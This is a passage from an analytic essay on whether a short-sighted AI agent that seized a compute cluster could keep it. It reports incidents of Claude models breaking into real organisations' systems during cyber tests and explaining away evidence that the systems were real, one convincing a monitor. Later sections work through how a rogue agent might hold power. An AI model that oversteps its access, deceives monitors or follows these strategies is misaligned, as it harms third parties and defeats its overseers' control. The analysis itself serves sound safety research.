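In a business, a mistake can take weeks to show. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had AI agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery dates or forgot their orders, and they rarely recovered. The failures had no clear link to when a model's working memory filled up, so a bigger memory alone might not have prevented them.

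A second version lasted a simulated year and added suppliers that overcharged or went out of business. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. Both fell far short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make. These agents could keep a business running for a year, which requires some of what the agent on the cluster would need, such as a second supplier, but nobody in the simulation was trying to shut the business down.

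Games can test an AI against opponents. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and betray one another to conquer Europe. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. When it chose its messages, it considered only what players would do that turn, not how a message might affect its relationships later. This supports the defenders, because an agent that looked ahead so little in its diplomacy still did well against opponents who schemed. But Cicero played anonymously, in games that lasted hours, so its opponents had little chance to study it.

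Opponents who can study a program do much better against it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) trained an attacker to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. People could also learn its method and beat KataGo. A later team trained defences against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

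The critics expect people who have lost power to study an AI as KataGo's attackers studied KataGo. However, KataGo lost because it misjudged a type of position that its attackers had learned to create, not because its planning horizon was short. It searches many moves ahead in every position, and searching further wouldn't necessarily have prevented the loss.

### Four break-ins without a plan

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find hidden text on a fictional company's machine. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in a longer assessment in September.

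| Model | What it gained access to | How the episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | It broke in after failing to abort its task; Anthropic found the run seven months later |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | It realised that the company was real, but no run stopped for that reason |
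| Mythos 5 | Fifteen systems that ran its malicious software, then a security firm's database | The public software registry removed the program after about an hour |
| Internal research model | One company's application | It realised that the target was real and stopped |

In July Anthropic thought these episodes were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it called the models' behaviour misaligned. It found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide their actions, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

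The agent on the cluster behaves similarly. The models took what seemed useful for the job and had no plan to keep it. They also clearly had more skill at breaking in than good judgment. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When real systems began running its software, it assumed they were part of the exercise. An agent that reads evidence this way could see the security firm tracing its payments and decide the inquiries were routine.

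Mythos 5 could judge the situation better when it wasn't in the middle of a task, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of ability. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence without the earlier part of the run, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

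Four incidents can't show how often this would happen outside tests. The models were following instructions to attack, and they ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The incidents also can't show whether a model could hold what it had taken, because nobody was trying to take it back, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. The models didn't need the access once they had the hidden text, so their lack of a plan to keep it may reflect the task rather than their limits.

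According to Help Net Security, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service on which they were training. The cluster's owners would be responding in the same way if they cut the power to the building.

### How long the gap would last

Together, these results suggest that an AI could be much better at breaking into things than at planning for a long contest, at least in 2026. Training probably contributes to this. Developers can reward a model for code that passes its tests, but they find it harder to reward a decision whose results take months to appear.

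Nobody has measured how fast AI planning horizons are growing. Suppose an AI can foresee its opponents' moves three days ahead but needs to foresee them three months ahead. Its planning horizon would have to grow thirtyfold, which is almost five doublings. If planning horizons doubled as fast as METR's time horizons, this would take about 18 months, or three years at half that speed.

AI might gain foresight sooner if it speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast that AI researchers better than the best human teams would probably arrive during 2027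 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Choosing a research direction means betting on results that come much later, so an AI that did this well would not be short-sighted.

The critics' scenario may therefore describe only a few years of AI development. But an agent that seized the cluster would keep running the same model unless it found a way to replace it, while the cluster's owners could buy a new one every few months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the AI systems on sale after a year would have time horizons ten times as long. Barak and Edelman expected in 2022 that humans would have good short-term AI on their side, and by the end of a long contest the owners might have the better long-term AI too.

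### Getting foresight after the seizure

The agent could try to catch up by training a better planner on the chips it has taken. If each of its ten thousand chips performs $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, the $10^{30}$ operations that Karnofsky assumed for training an AI to do any remote job would take

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{4}\times 10^{15}} = 10^{11}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 3,200 years. Giving an existing model some extra training would be far quicker. A run of $10^{24}$ operations would take 28 hours. The agent would then need something to train it on. It could simulate contests with the owners, but the simulated owners would only use methods that the agent had thought of, and the Go attackers won with one that KataGo's developers had not. The training would also take chips away from the late job, which was the reason for the theft.

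If a better planner already exists and the agent can get a copy, it could have the planner running the same day. A delay of a few weeks might not ruin its chances. In the earlier example, perfect foresight raised the agent's chance of keeping power for a year from 7% to 35%. If the agent gains that foresight after four weeks, the chance is 31%, and after six months it is 16%. But the owners will probably fight hardest at the beginning. If the agent has a 20% chance of losing power each week for the first month, it has a 41% chance of still holding power when the planner is running at the end of that month.

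The agent might hire advisers instead. In one afternoon, a security consultant and a lawyer could tell it to move its backups, stock up on chips and expect court orders. But they would have to be willing to work for it, and it would have to pay them before the bank froze its account. They might also report it to its owners. An agent that can't see three months ahead can't easily tell good advice about that period from bad, and would find out only when the advice succeeded or failed.

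In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli writes that an unwise prince cannot be well advised unless he happens to put himself entirely in the hands of one very prudent man, who would soon take the state from him. The agent would face a similar danger if it relied on a better AI planner. It would have to give the planner enough control to defend the cluster, and the planner might use the ten thousand chips for other purposes. Human developers can't yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and an agent that stole the chips as a shortcut seems unlikely to be more careful about the planner's goals.

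If the successor betrayed the agent, the owners would be worse off than before, because the cluster would now be held by an AI that could plan. An agent that understood the risk of betrayal might decide not to build a successor, but one too short-sighted to see it might go ahead. The critics may therefore be right that a short-sighted AI would lose what it took but wrong that people would get it back.

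The agent also has to realise that it needs help. If finding and testing a new planner takes two weeks, the agent must see the need at least two weeks before the first attack that it can't handle alone. An agent with a three-day planning horizon would see the need too late, even if the owners didn't hide their preparations. Unless the agent improves its planning for some other reason, its planning horizon must be at least as long as the time it takes to get a better planner.

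An AI with poor foresight could use knowledge to compensate. Today's models have read a great deal about coups, sieges and lawsuits, and an agent doesn't have to predict a particular attack to know that people who have lost $30 million in cash and a building full of chips tend to try to recover them. It could follow a rule such as "after taking anything valuable, ask a fresh copy what could go wrong". The fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better than the one doing the task, so this might work even without a better model, though the copies would still share the model's other blind spots. The answer would also depend on how the agent asked. In an Anthropic test, Mythos 5's reasoning convinced a monitor reading it that the environment was simulated. A fresh copy given the agent's own account of the theft might likewise see nothing to worry about.
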